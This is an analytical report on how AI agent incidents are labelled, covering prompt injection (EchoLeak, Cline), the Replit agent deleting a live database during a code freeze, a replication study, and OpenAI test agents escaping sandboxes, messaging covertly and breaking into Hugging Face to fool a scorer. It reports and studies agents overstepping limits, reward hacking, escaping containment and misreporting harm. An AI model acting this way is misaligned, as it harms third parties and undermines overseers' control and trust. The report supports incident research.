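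The attacker's role in EchoLeak matters more under the guidance on training and evaluating advanced agents that NIST and two other US agencies published in October 2026. The guidance defines a "control incident" as a significant breach of an agent's limits that neither an operator nor an adversary directed, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. TechRadar's opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* points out that actions caused by prompt injection count as instructed and so fall outside the definition. An injection like EchoLeak's would therefore be an agent's act in AIR, because the agent performed it, but not a control incident under the guidance, because an adversary directed it.

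### A record that people could dispute

AIR-2026-0036 also has the role "agent acted". Kumar and colleagues summarise its harm as the use of an exposed release token to publish an unauthorised version of a software package. This is very probably the February 2026 attack on the coding tool Cline. According to the AI Incident Database's *Cline CLI* page, an unknown actor reportedly obtained publishing credentials by using prompt injection against a Claude-powered workflow that sorted Cline's incoming bug reports, and by exploiting a weakness in how Cline's build system stored files. On 17 February, someone used a token that still worked to release a version of Cline that installed an unrelated program, OpenClaw, on users' computers.

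If the consequential step was the agent following the hidden instructions, the agent acted. If it was the release of the package, a person chose to publish it with a stolen token, and the zero-click rule no longer supports labeling the agent as the actor. "AI was the target" is also defensible, because the attacker targeted the workflow. "Human acted on output" fits poorly, because the attacker used stolen credentials and did not rely on any advice from the agent. The entry in GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Cline package* attributes the release to "an unauthorized party" and names no agent as the actor.

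The paper doesn't list which records carry the flag, so it's unclear whether this one does. It is a useful example because the facts are fairly well known. Two raters could agree on every step of the attack and still choose different roles, because the rules don't specify which step counts when a chain includes both an agent's act and a person's.

A similar problem can arise without an attacker. *AI Agents Gone Rogue*, by the software company Oso, describes an incident at Meta in which an employee acted on an agent's advice, and sensitive data became accessible to unauthorised employees for about two hours. Oso attributes this to "a single unsanctioned agent action". But the employee took the step that led to the exposure, which points to "human acted on output".

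Kumar and colleagues also give most records one or more codes from a list of ten security risks for agents by OWASP, a software security organisation. These codes could record more of what happened at Meta. One covers people who rely too much on an agent's wrong output and take the consequential action themselves. Another, "rogue agents", covers agents that act outside their authorised scope. Both could apply to the Meta incident, and 350 of the 451 records with OWASP codes have more than one. But "rogue agents" also includes agents that an adversary operates, so it doesn't separate misalignment from misuse either.

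Allmendinger and colleagues avoid part of the difficulty by having raters judge who stood between the system's act and the people it harmed. Their four levels range from no human review to a person using the system as a tool. In the Meta incident, a person carried out the agent's advice. This fits their "human-in-the-loop" level, which a rater can choose without denying that the agent contributed. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, also distinguishes acting from advising, but uses the distinction to help decide whether a system counts as agentic. A system that only returns output for a person to act on does not.

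### Where the disputed records fall

Kumar and colleagues flagged 113 of the 487 records, or 23%, as having a debatable causal role. They don't break this figure down by role, but when they removed the flagged records, 315 of the 380 agent-acted records remained, so 65 of those had been flagged. The other 48 flagged records must belong to the remaining three roles.

| Causal role | Records | Disputed | Undisputed |
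|---|---|---|---|
| Agent acted | 380 | 65 (17%) | 315 |
| All other roles | 107 | 48 (45%) | 59 |
| Total | 487 | 113 (23%) | 374 |

Only two records are "elicitation only", so at least 46 of the 48 have the role "AI was the target" or "human acted on output". Nearly half of the decisions that the agent's own act was not central are therefore open to question. This suggests that the hardest distinction is between an agent that acts and one that somebody attacks or relies on, as in the Cline and Meta cases.

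The gap between 17% and 45% is large mainly because there are 315 clear cases of agents acting and only 59 clear cases of anything else. If all 113 disputes were about whether the agent had acted, the curator would have put 65 on one side and 48 on the other, a fairly even split. Some disputes could also be between "AI was the target" and "human acted on output", but the published totals don't show how many.

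As coded, 78% of the records have the role "agent acted", the largest category. That share would fall to 65% if every disputed record moved out of the role, and rise to 88% if every disputed record moved into it.

### What the disputes do to a finding

Kumar and colleagues tested how much the disputes affect the share of agent-acted records with realized harm. They report the first two rows of this table in full but give only percentages for the last two, so the counts in those rows are calculated from their totals.

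| Treatment of disputed records | Agent-acted records | With realized harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the labels as coded | 380 | 124 | 33% |
| Remove all disputed records | 315 | 100 | 32% |
| Reassign them to make the share as low as possible | 370–375 | 100 | 27% |
| Reassign them to make the share as high as possible | 368–373 | 153–158 | 42% |

Removing the disputed records makes almost no difference to the share of agent-acted records that involve realized harm. Of the 65 disputed agent-acted records, 24 (37%) involve realized harm, close to the 33% for the whole group. But this check doesn't test the effect of adding records from the 48 disputed ones outside the group, some of which might belong in it.

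Depending on how the disputed records are assigned, the share of "agent acted" records with realized harm could range from 27% to 42%. The highest share comes from counting every disputed record with realized harm as "agent acted" and moving every disputed record without it to another role. The lowest comes from doing the opposite. Neither extreme is realistic, since it would be a strange coincidence if the correct role always depended on whether anyone was harmed. As Kumar and colleagues explain, the two figures are limits on what the labels allow, not a margin of error from sampling. At either limit, most agent-acted records involve no realized harm. A comparison with the 42% for "AI was the target" is much less secure, because the gap could disappear and reassigning records would also change that category's share.

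The same limits reveal something that the paper doesn't report. Let *r* be the number of disputed records outside "agent acted" that involve realized harm. Then:

highest share = (124 + r) / (339 + r)

lowest share = 100 / (404 − r)

The 339 consists of the 315 undisputed agent-acted records and the 24 disputed ones with realized harm. The 404 consists of the same 315, the 41 disputed agent-acted records without realized harm, and all 48 disputed records from other roles. We then subtract *r*, the number of disputed records from other roles with realized harm. Only values of *r* from 29 to 34 give both 42% and 27% after rounding. Adding the 24 gives 53 to 58 disputed records with realized harm, out of 184.

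About 30% of the records with realized harm have a disputed cause, compared with 18% to 20% of those without. One likely reason is that researchers design their demonstrations and can document each step, whereas real incidents involve more people and leave worse evidence. The security company Manifold separately collected 59 agent incidents, and companies had fully disclosed the root cause in only 24% of them, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) treats activity logs, system documentation and information about tools as key to finding the cause, and recommends that developers and deployers keep them for investigators. Such records would help when nobody knows what the agent did, but they wouldn't settle a case like Cline's, where the difficulty is in the rule.

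### A flag set by a curator

The "disputed" flag on these records is slightly misleading, because it doesn't mean that two raters disagreed. One curator made or settled the initial labels. A second person then checked all 487 records but could see the existing labels. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this was not independent annotation, so they report no agreement statistic, such as exact match or kappa.

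The 23% is thus closer to a forecast of where raters would disagree, and it depends on how readily the curator used the flag. The paper's only guidance is to flag "borderline" or "ambiguous" cases. Two independent raters might disagree about records the curator thought were obvious and agree about many that the curator flagged. People also tend to accept a label already in front of them, so the second reviewer may have left some doubtful roles unchallenged.

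The curator may not have started from a blank record either. According to the website of Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, a rule engine classifies the records and a curator reviews them. The paper describes such rules for the OWASP codes but attributes the initial labels to the curator. If the rules also proposed causal roles, both people were checking a suggestion. Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest they consider relevant to both collection and coding.

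Of the 487 records, 285 are responsible disclosures or research demonstrations, and only five of those involve realized harm, so the 23% is not a rate for real-world harms. Even the figure for records with realized harm, about 30%, covers only incidents that people chose to publish and the curators found. A single source with many records can change the results more than the disputed labels do. Among records of generative systems in which the agent acted, 24% involve realized harm. Excluding the 75 records from one security research site, embracethered.com, none of which involves realized harm, raises this to 31%.

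## Labelling agent incidents and testing the reported cause

Kumar and colleagues' registry relied on one curator, but Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, had two language models label 253 agent incidents separately. They then rebuilt 96 of the incidents offline to test whether the reported cause would produce the harm again. They call the whole procedure ROGUE-AI.

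The incidents first became public between January 2025 and October 2026. In each, an agent used a tool, such as a command line or a mailbox, in a way that caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal. Like the registry, the collection includes researchers' attacks on real products, so many of the incidents may have harmed nobody.

### Six labels for each incident

The two raters were Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which come from different companies. Each received only the same annotation guide and a record of the incident. Both labelled 252 of the incidents.

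| Field | What the rater decides | Labels | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Who, if anybody, was hostile | None, author of content the agent read, supplier of a component, somebody in conversation with the agent, owner | 0.88 |
| Setting | Where the agent was at work | Eleven settings, such as coding or web browsing | Between 0.65 and 0.88 |
| Root cause | Why the agent's action produced the harm | Eleven causes | Between 0.65 and 0.88 |
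| Harm | What kind of harm followed | Kinds such as data loss and data disclosure | Between 0.65 and 0.88 |
| Needs training | Whether reproducing the incident would require training a model | Yes, no | 0.66 |
| Agent decision | Whether a decision by the agent caused the harm | Yes, no | 0.65 |

There is no field for intent. The "adversary" field comes closest to human intent, and "agent decision" comes closest to whether the system acted. The models agreed much more on "adversary". This is plausible because the writer of a prompt injection report nearly always explains that somebody planted the text, while judging that an agent "decided" something takes some interpretation.

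Part of the gap comes from how often each label occurs. The final label for the agent's decision was "yes" in at least 199 of the 253 incidents, or 79%. If both models chose "yes" that often, they would agree by chance on about 67% of incidents, and a kappa of 0.65 would mean they agreed on about 88%.

The models disagreed on at least one field in 134 incidents, more than half. Even a low rate of disagreement per field can produce a share this high, because each incident gave them six chances to disagree. If they had matched on 88% of the ratings in every field, and the mismatches were unrelated, about 54% of the incidents would still have had at least one mismatch.

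A third model, GPT-5.6-luna, settled these disagreements by majority, except on 22 ratings where all three models chose different labels. For those, a further model run applied the guide's tie-break rules, and an author made the final decision. The 22 ratings must concern the adversary, setting, root cause or harm, because the other questions are yes-or-no and can't have three different answers.

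When several causes fit, the main rule is to choose the one closest to the agent's decision. Raters may use "untrusted component" only if a tool or package was itself malicious or was changed after approval. They may use "unchecked authority" only if no other cause fits. The table gives the results for the 199 incidents that qualified for replication, 72 of which caused harm in the wild.

| Root cause | The agent's action produced the harm because | All | In the wild |
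|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted instruction | It followed text from a web page, email or similar source as an instruction | 82 | 2 |
| Unchecked authority | It took a high-impact step that a human process would have checked or limited | 27 | 21 |
| Goal overreach | It left its scope, tampered with tests or shutdown, or escaped a sandbox | 27 | 10 |
| Wrong target | It acted on the wrong database, path, recipient, amount or similar | 25 | 23 |
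| Instruction disregard | It broke an explicit rule from its user or owner | 8 | 7 |
| Four other causes | | 30 | 9 |

The rule about unchecked authority makes excessive permissions look rarer than they are. If an agent with full administrator rights deletes the wrong database without asking anyone, the label is "wrong target", even though a confirmation step might have saved the data. Li and Bickersteth's instructions also referred to the nearest cause, but Wang and colleagues define it as the cause closest to the agent's decision. This favours explanations about what the agent did over those about what a company allowed it to do.

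### Attackers in demonstrations and in the wild

Wang and colleagues found an adversary in 88 of the 89 attacks researchers had demonstrated on products, but in only 10 of the 72 incidents that caused real-world harm. The share of incidents involving an adversary therefore depends heavily on how many demonstrations a collection includes.

Another reason only 10 of the 72 incidents had an attacker is that Wang and colleagues excluded incidents in which an agent did what its malicious owner wanted. They excluded these incidents, which are the clearest cases of misuse, because they wanted to replicate harmful decisions by agents. The low count therefore doesn't conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that malicious use applied to 40% of generative AI incidents.

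### Relabelling the 72 harms

To check the labels on the 72 real-world harms, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.6-luna label them again without showing it the existing labels. It matched them on whether an attacker was present in 66 incidents, or 92%, but kappa was only 0.68. Only one set of counts fits both figures and the 62 incidents without an attacker, so the whole comparison can be reconstructed:

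| Existing label | New label: attacker | New label: no attacker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| No attacker | 4 | 58 | 62 |
| Total | 12 | 60 | 72 |

The agreement expected by chance is (10 × 12 + 62 × 60) / 72², or about 0.74. Kappa is then (0.917 − 0.741) / (1 − 0.741), or 0.68. Most of the 92% agreement comes from the 58 incidents that both labelled as having no attacker. At least one label has an attacker in 14 incidents, and both do in only 8. In *AStockArena* (2026), a study of financial agents, a dominant label had a stronger effect. Two sets of annotations matched on 94% of 1,293 items, but kappa was 0.49.

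The disagreements hardly affect the main finding. Even if all 14 incidents had an attacker, 58 of the 72 (81%) would still have had none. It is much less certain which incidents belong in the small group with attackers, so anyone studying that group should read the original reports.

For the root cause, GPT-5.6-luna matched the existing label in only 55 of the 72 incidents (76%). Kappa was still slightly higher, at 0.70, because the labels are spread over several causes, which lowers the agreement expected by chance to about 21%.

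But GPT-5.6-luna had already helped settle the disputed labels, and it could easily have made the same choices again for the same reasons. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026) found that a model agreed with itself more than with another model. Claude Haiku 4.5 twice labelled the mechanisms behind errors in other models' reasoning, and kappa between the two runs was 0.98. Kappa between Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was 0.81. A model that had played no part in the original labels might therefore have agreed with Wang and colleagues less often.

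One author also read 30 random incidents and agreed with the adversary and root-cause labels in all 30. Wang and colleagues don't describe this check as blind. Someone who sees the label "wrong target" only has to decide whether it is reasonable, which is easier than choosing one of eleven causes. If two causes fit an incident, the same reader could accept either.

The blind relabelling suggests that this matters. If an independent rater had a 76% chance of choosing the existing root cause for each incident, the probability of matching all 30 would be about 1 in 3,000. The author may have been a better rater than GPT-5.6-luna, and the 30 incidents came from a different sample. Still, the perfect score probably means that the labels are defensible, not that another person would have chosen them.

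### When the source contradicts the headline

Raters can also agree on a label because they read the same mistaken report. Wang and colleagues had Claude models compare each record with the most detailed source they could open, such as a company's account of the failure or a researcher's disclosure. The models confirmed 168 records without changes and 76 after a correction. Another 2 conflicted with their sources, and 7 remained unconfirmed.

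Most corrections concerned a number, a date or a model name, so they seldom changed the type of cause. A wrong model name can still attribute an incident to the wrong developer. But in one of the two contradicted records, the corrected account no longer involved an agent.

In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that the finished season of a reality show, *The Challenge Sverige*, had vanished about five weeks before its premiere. Its unnamed sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the season. Early coverage such as TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* mentioned the agent in the headline, although the broadcaster, TV4, had confirmed only a "technical breakdown". The Romanian outlet Observator News reported in *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show,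 pierdut înainte de premieră* that TV4's own news desk had also repeated the claim about AI.

TV4's explanation changed during the day. It first said it knew nothing about AI being involved, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, a Russian report. Its programme director then denied that an AI agent had acted independently. Finally, TV4 said it had investigated and traced the loss to "the human factor" at Mastiff, "not AI".

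Wang and colleagues treat this as a human mistake that was reported in a headline as an agent's. TV4's conclusion supports them, but outsiders can't check it because TV4 has kept the details of its investigation private, as Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* notes. Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* treats AI's role as disputed because the programme director did not entirely rule it out.

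"The human factor" could mean that an employee deleted the files by hand. It could also mean that an employee gave an agent too much access or a careless instruction, although "not AI" makes this less likely. Two raters could follow the guide correctly and still disagree, because one with only Aftonbladet's account would label the event as an agent's decision, while one with only TV4's statement would not count it as an agent incident.

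### Three readings of the Replit deletion

People mostly agree on what happened when a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database in July 2025, but the root cause is still hard to choose. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building a web app with the agent. He had told it not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). On the ninth day, during a code freeze (a period when nobody may change the code), Lemkin found that the agent had deleted the database. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion.

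| Reading | Evidence for it | Closest label | What might have prevented the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent broke an instruction | The code freeze and Lemkin's repeated orders | Instruction disregard | An agent that stops and asks |
| The agent had too much authority | It held credentials for the live database | Unchecked authority | Restricted credentials or a confirmation step |
| Development work and the live site shared a database | Work on the app reached live data | Wrong target | A separate database for development |

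The incident could be labelled "instruction disregard", which seems the more obvious choice because the annotation guide uses a code freeze as its example, or "wrong target", which explicitly includes acting on the wrong database. The tie-break rule doesn't clearly favour either, since the agent chose both to act during the freeze and to run commands that reached live data. The rule does exclude "unchecked authority", because other causes fit, even though an engineer might well start by revoking the agent's credentials.

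Press reports and database entries mostly emphasise that the agent disobeyed instructions. The model-written summary in OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) begins with the assistant ignoring explicit orders. The headline of Nolan's *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* (2025) quotes the agent's apology for a "catastrophic failure on my part".

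The apology is poor evidence of the cause. In the question that Tom's Hardware quotes, Lemkin had already accused the agent of deleting the database without permission during a freeze. The agent was also unreliable about the consequences. It told Lemkin that it couldn't undo the deletion, but The Stack, a technology news site, found that Replit's documentation described a way to restore earlier versions, including the database. Replit recovered the data, according to an article reposted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, but the OECD's entry describes the loss as permanent.

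In Wang and colleagues' own tests, agents often gave misleading accounts of what they had done. Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 18 of 49. Wang and colleagues therefore ignored the agents' explanations and tested causes by changing the environment.

### With and without the shared database

Wang and colleagues treat an incident report as a claim that an agent causes harm more often when a particular hazard is present. For a given model, they estimate:

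effect of the hazard = P(harm, hazard present) − P(harm, hazard removed)

The experimenters decide whether the hazard is present and keep everything else the same. For Replit, the hazard is the shared database.

In the rebuilt incident, an agent works on a demonstration app under a code freeze, and a user reports that the search for executives doesn't work. The preview, test and live versions all use one database, as documented in a file. The app's tests begin by recreating the table of executives in that database, so an agent that runs them to check its repair wipes 1,206 live records. In the control, the tests create their tables in a temporary database. After each session, a program checks whether the live records are still there.

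Five current models from four companies wiped the live records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. This is good evidence that a shared database can cause an agent to delete live records during an ordinary repair, without an attacker or a goal of causing damage.

Models varied widely around the average. GPT-5.6-luna deleted nothing in its 6 main sessions or in 60 repetitions, so its true deletion rate is probably below about 6%. GPT-5.6-sol deleted nothing in three sessions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wiped the records in one of three. Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash presumably account for most of the harm. When Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in their makers' coding products, both asked for permission because of the freeze.

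The shared database had no measurable effect on GPT-5.6-luna. The result could have been quite different for Replit's original agent, especially after nine days of conversation with Lemkin. In the rebuilt incident, a test run also deletes the records, so if the original agent used a direct command, the experiment tests a somewhat different decision.

Wang and colleagues built 108 such replications, some covering the same incident. They report reproducing the harm in 89%, but that figure includes later attempts that used older or weaker models or altered the replications. In the main runs, at least one of the five current models caused harm in 57 of the 108 (53%), and the difference from the control was statistically clear in 32. They could not reproduce EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft's Copilot, even in the later attempts.

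A replication can fail even when the report is true, because the report may omit something essential. Of the 51 replications that caused no harm in the main runs, 11 needed a product detail that the report had left out. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, warns of a similar problem in its collection *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, where limited public information makes many incidents harder to grade.

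The people or models who rebuild an incident can fill such gaps differently. GPT-5.6-sol rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the existing versions. The overall rates were close, with harm in 11 of 30 sessions for the new versions and 11 of 33 for the old ones. But in only 6 of the 11 incidents did the two versions agree on whether the harm recurred. A pooled rate can therefore hide disagreement between rebuilt versions, just as it can between raters.

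### What removing one cause leaves open

The models had little chance to cause harm in the Replit controls, because running the tests against a temporary database can't wipe live records. Before testing a model, Wang and colleagues checked that even a deliberately reckless agent could not cause this harm in the control. How often the models caused harm with the shared database is therefore more informative than the absence of harm in the controls.

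Removing the shared database prevented the harm, but the database wasn't necessarily the only cause. The freeze applied in both versions, so comparing them can't show how much the broken instruction contributed. Some agents stopped to ask for permission, which suggests that respecting the freeze would also have prevented the harm. Credentials that didn't reach the live database would very likely have prevented it too. The experiment supports the claim that the shared database contributed, but it doesn't show which of the three root causes a rater should choose.

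Another experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how often several causes are present. They took 208 harmful sessions from across the replications, stopped each just before the harmful step, and let the same model choose that step again five times with one change, such as removing the task's request for the step, adding a warning about the hazard, or repeating the user's rule. They counted a change as a cause if it at least halved the rate of harm and a neutral note of the same length did not.

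They found at least one cause in 118 sessions and more than one in 62 of these (53%). In Li and colleagues' data, by contrast, at most 12% of incidents had several failure modes. The figures measure different things, since the first covers simulated sessions and the second covers public incidents. But many records probably list a single cause because nobody could test the others.

These experiments also provide some evidence about whether the agents expected the harm, which matters for the MIT taxonomy's definition of "intentional". Another model checked 164 harmful sessions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash and found none in which the agent named the hazard in its text before acting. In 64 of these sessions, the agent had already read something that revealed the hazard. Most raters would probably call these outcomes unintentional, although an agent's text may not reflect everything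 that influenced its choice.

It is harder to say the same of 42 of the 208 sessions, in which the model usually repeated the harmful step even after a warning that named the hazard and its consequence. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash account for 37 of the 42. A rater could call the harm in those repeats "expected" because the warning described it, or could argue that the model read the warning but didn't take it into account.

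No version of the experiment can show who was responsible for the loss of Lemkin's data. Replit supplied the agent and hosted both the app and the database, and the AI Incident Database's *Replit* page lists the company as developer and deployer. Lemkin kept using the agent on live data after complaining of "rogue changes". Either could have prevented the deletion by acting differently. Whether Replit should have separated the databases, or Lemkin should have stopped earlier, depends on what each knew and on what a customer can reasonably expect from a coding product.

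## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face under different schemes

The Replit agent deleted the data of a customer whose app it was working on. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills at the time, and no person directed the attack. Both companies and a team of outside investigators have published detailed accounts, so the evidence is much better than for most incidents, but raters could still disagree about most of the labels.

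### What happened

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether an agent can break into a piece of software through one specified vulnerability. The agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a hidden code. The agents worked in sandboxes, closed environments that should have kept them off the internet and apart from one another. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do without them, according to the technical report it published in August.

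Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym estimates that the specified vulnerability doesn't allow a break-in on 30% to 40% of the targets. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any model. Those 198 make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

On 8 July an agent given an impossible task worked out how to leave messages for other agents in an internal software service that they all used. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way by 13 July, many of them about ways to cheat on the test. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

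Agents also got onto the internet, where they found Hugging Face login details that people had left exposed. Between 11 and 13 July they used the details to get into the company's internal systems and download private code and data. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

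### What the agents wanted

The early explanation was that the agents had gone looking for the answers. Fortune (2026) reported this in late July, along with OpenAI's statement that the models acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". Wijk and colleagues think most of the agents were instead mainly looking for information about how the scoring worked.

By then the agents had a way to calculate the hidden codes without solving the tasks. They believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject codes obtained this way, so they looked for ways to fool it and hoped to find clues in Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI wasn't running such a check, so the agents could have passed the test without attacking anyone.

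The evidence on motives comes from an AI analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The analysis classified about 60 as mainly trying to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30 as mainly trying to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts. When several motives could be listed for each agent, 97 were classified as interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records, and 21 in helping other agents.

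Wijk and colleagues present this finding tentatively. They write that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by interest in the scorer, that the two main motives were often hard to tell apart, and that they had no time to check the classifications carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the motives, although instances of the same model had taken part in the attack. The investigators warn that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about.

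The split between 60 and 30 could therefore be quite wrong, but this hardly affects the labels, because an agent that wants the answers and one that wants to fool the scorer are both breaking into Hugging Face to pass a test. The conclusion that the agents broke in to pass a test is much better supported, because it also fits the messages they sent and the work they assigned to one another.

The agents often recognised that the attack was off limits. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another carried on because "task impossible, peers doing it". One agent decided not to take part because the activity was malicious. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

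### The labels and what decides them

The AI Incident Database records the attack as Incident 1604 and lists OpenAI as developer, deployer and harmed party. Wang and colleagues also include it in their catalogue and write that no attacker directed the agents, which corresponds to "none" in their adversary field. This report's author assigned all the labels in the following table by applying the schemes' definitions, so they are not published codings.

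| Scheme and field | Author's label | Deciding definition | Closest rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSETv0, intent | Accident | The harm very probably arose because the system acted in an unexpected way | Deliberate or expected |
| CSETv1, intent | Not for harm | Nobody developed or deployed the AI to perform the harm | Designed for harm, but caused a different harm |
| GMF, failures | Unsafe exposure or access; reward hacking (a new label) | A technical failure that almost certainly applies is "known" | The same labels, marked "potential" |
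| MIT, entity | AI | "A decision or action made by an AI system" | Human |
| MIT, intent | Intentional | "An expected outcome from pursuing a goal" | Unintentional |
| Agent Incident Registry, causal role | Agent acted | The system took the consequential step without a person choosing it | None that fits well |
| ROGUE-AI, root cause | Goal overreach | The agent left its scope, tampered with tests or escaped a sandbox | Instruction disregard |

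**CSETv0.** "Accident" is the best label because OpenAI, which had operational control, didn't expect its agents to attack another company. But people at OpenAI had seen parts of this behaviour before. On 26 May an internal team noticed an agent using an earlier message board and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June responders traced unusual network activity to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop. A rater who counts these employees as a responsible party could argue that the agents behaved "more or less as expected". That argument would be weak, because expecting agents to probe their sandbox is different from expecting them to break into Hugging Face.

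**CSETv1.** OpenAI deployed the agents to attack software, with some safeguards off, but their assigned targets were test programs, and breaking into those hurts nobody. A rater who thinks any hacking agent is designed for harm would choose the option that also covers an autonomous weapon hitting its own side. By that reasoning, though, an ordinary security test would count as designed for harm whenever something went wrong.

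**GMF.** Annotators usually have to infer technical failures from the harm, but in this case OpenAI has examined the training. It found that some models had earned rewards without doing their tasks as intended, which is called reward hacking. For example, one agent was supposed to recreate a software library but copied the hidden original instead. OpenAI also found that cheating became more common over the training runs behind the attack.

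The agents' attempts to cheat are well documented, so an annotator could mark reward hacking as "known". The annotator could also reasonably infer that the training caused these attempts, but "potential" would be the safer marking for a label about faulty training. GMF has no way to record OpenAI's decision to restart the tests after an earlier break-in.

Under the **MIT taxonomy**, "AI" is easy to defend as the entity, because the agents chose to attack Hugging Face. A rater could choose "human" only by tracing the attack back to the people who set up the test. Intent is much less clear. If the intent field refers to the agents, the break-in was intentional, because they expected to get into Hugging Face's systems and did this to pass their tests. If it refers to OpenAI, the break-in was unintentional. The table uses the agents' intent because Slattery and colleagues describe intent in terms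 of the entity's goal, although their own examples don't always follow this.

The attack is also hard to classify by timing. The agents that ran on the research model were "pre-deployment" because it had no end users, but the other 5% ran on a model that the public was already using.

The Agent Incident Registry covers events in which agents were "actors, targets, or consequential sources", according to Enkrypt AI. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents were clearly actors. They found the way in, divided up the work and carried it out, and no person approved any of the steps. The attack's disclosure class would be "safety failure", because no adversary triggered it.

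**ROGUE-AI.** Wang and colleagues assigned "goal overreach" to 21 of the 30 eligible incidents in companies' evaluation environments, and it fits this incident well. "Instruction disregard" also fits, because the instructions limited the agents to the specified vulnerability. A rater could defend "untrusted instruction" for some agents, since 25 of the 100 agents in the motive analysis joined at least partly because another agent had given them an assignment or a share of the work. The rater has to choose one root cause for about 700 agents, which did not all join for the same reason.

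### Accident, intentional act or organisational failure

The attack was an accident only from OpenAI's point of view. The best argument for calling it one is that OpenAI did not want it and gained nothing from it. OpenAI wanted to measure hacking skills, and the agents also broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure. The attack also depended on several coincidences: tasks that were unintentionally impossible, unknown flaws in the software around the sandbox, and a scoring check that existed only in the agents' reasoning. OpenAI calls this a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) uses "accidental" in a similar way. But the agents worked to get into Hugging Face's systems. One of them found working login details on 10 July, others looked for ways to use them, and hundreds joined the attack the next day, after an agent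 had found a way in.

One could call the attack an intentional act by an AI, because the agents had a goal, chose a means and often recognised that it was forbidden. The break-in was part of the plan, whereas the discrimination in the hiring tool example was a side effect that the company expected. Some agents also described malicious changes to Hugging Face's code in harmless-sounding terms. The attack therefore fits the usual meaning of misalignment, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

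There are two objections to this reading. The first is that an agent's written reasoning may not show what produced its behaviour, and many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them. This is a good reason to be careful about their motives, but days of coordinated work are hard to explain without any goal. The second is that the agents wanted access, not damage. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This makes little difference under the MIT definition, because the unauthorised access was itself a harm and the agents expected it.

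On a third reading, the main failure was in OpenAI's organisation. On 5 July its responders found that agents had taken control of the internal software service. OpenAI closed the holes it knew about and allowed the cyber tests to resume on 7 July. Agents set up a new message board the next day. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the agents' earlier messages. The monitoring alert that led OpenAI to discover the attack came only on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises OpenAI's technical report as showing that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

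OpenAI's later experiments also support this reading. The agents' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software from OpenAI's public products. These are OpenAI's own preliminary results, but they suggest that the same models would have been much less dangerous in a different setup.

Wang and colleagues provide some independent evidence. They gave 70 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents separate workspaces and left half of them without a key they needed. When a configuration file listed a shared message board, 11 of the 35 agents without a key asked for one there. When the file listed a read-only archive instead, none of the 70 agents posted, although the board was still running.

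One line in a file can therefore strongly affect whether agents start to coordinate. Forbidding coordination was less effective. In another run, where the agents were also told about scoring, 39 of the 50 agents without a key posted despite a rule against messaging other workers. The experiment didn't include a sandbox escape, so it tests only how the events of July began.

The evidence about OpenAI's organisation comes mostly from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to examine only a limited period. The investigators' remit also excluded the safeguards and OpenAI's response. Outsiders have therefore checked the agents' conduct far more thoroughly than the decisions of the people who ran the test.

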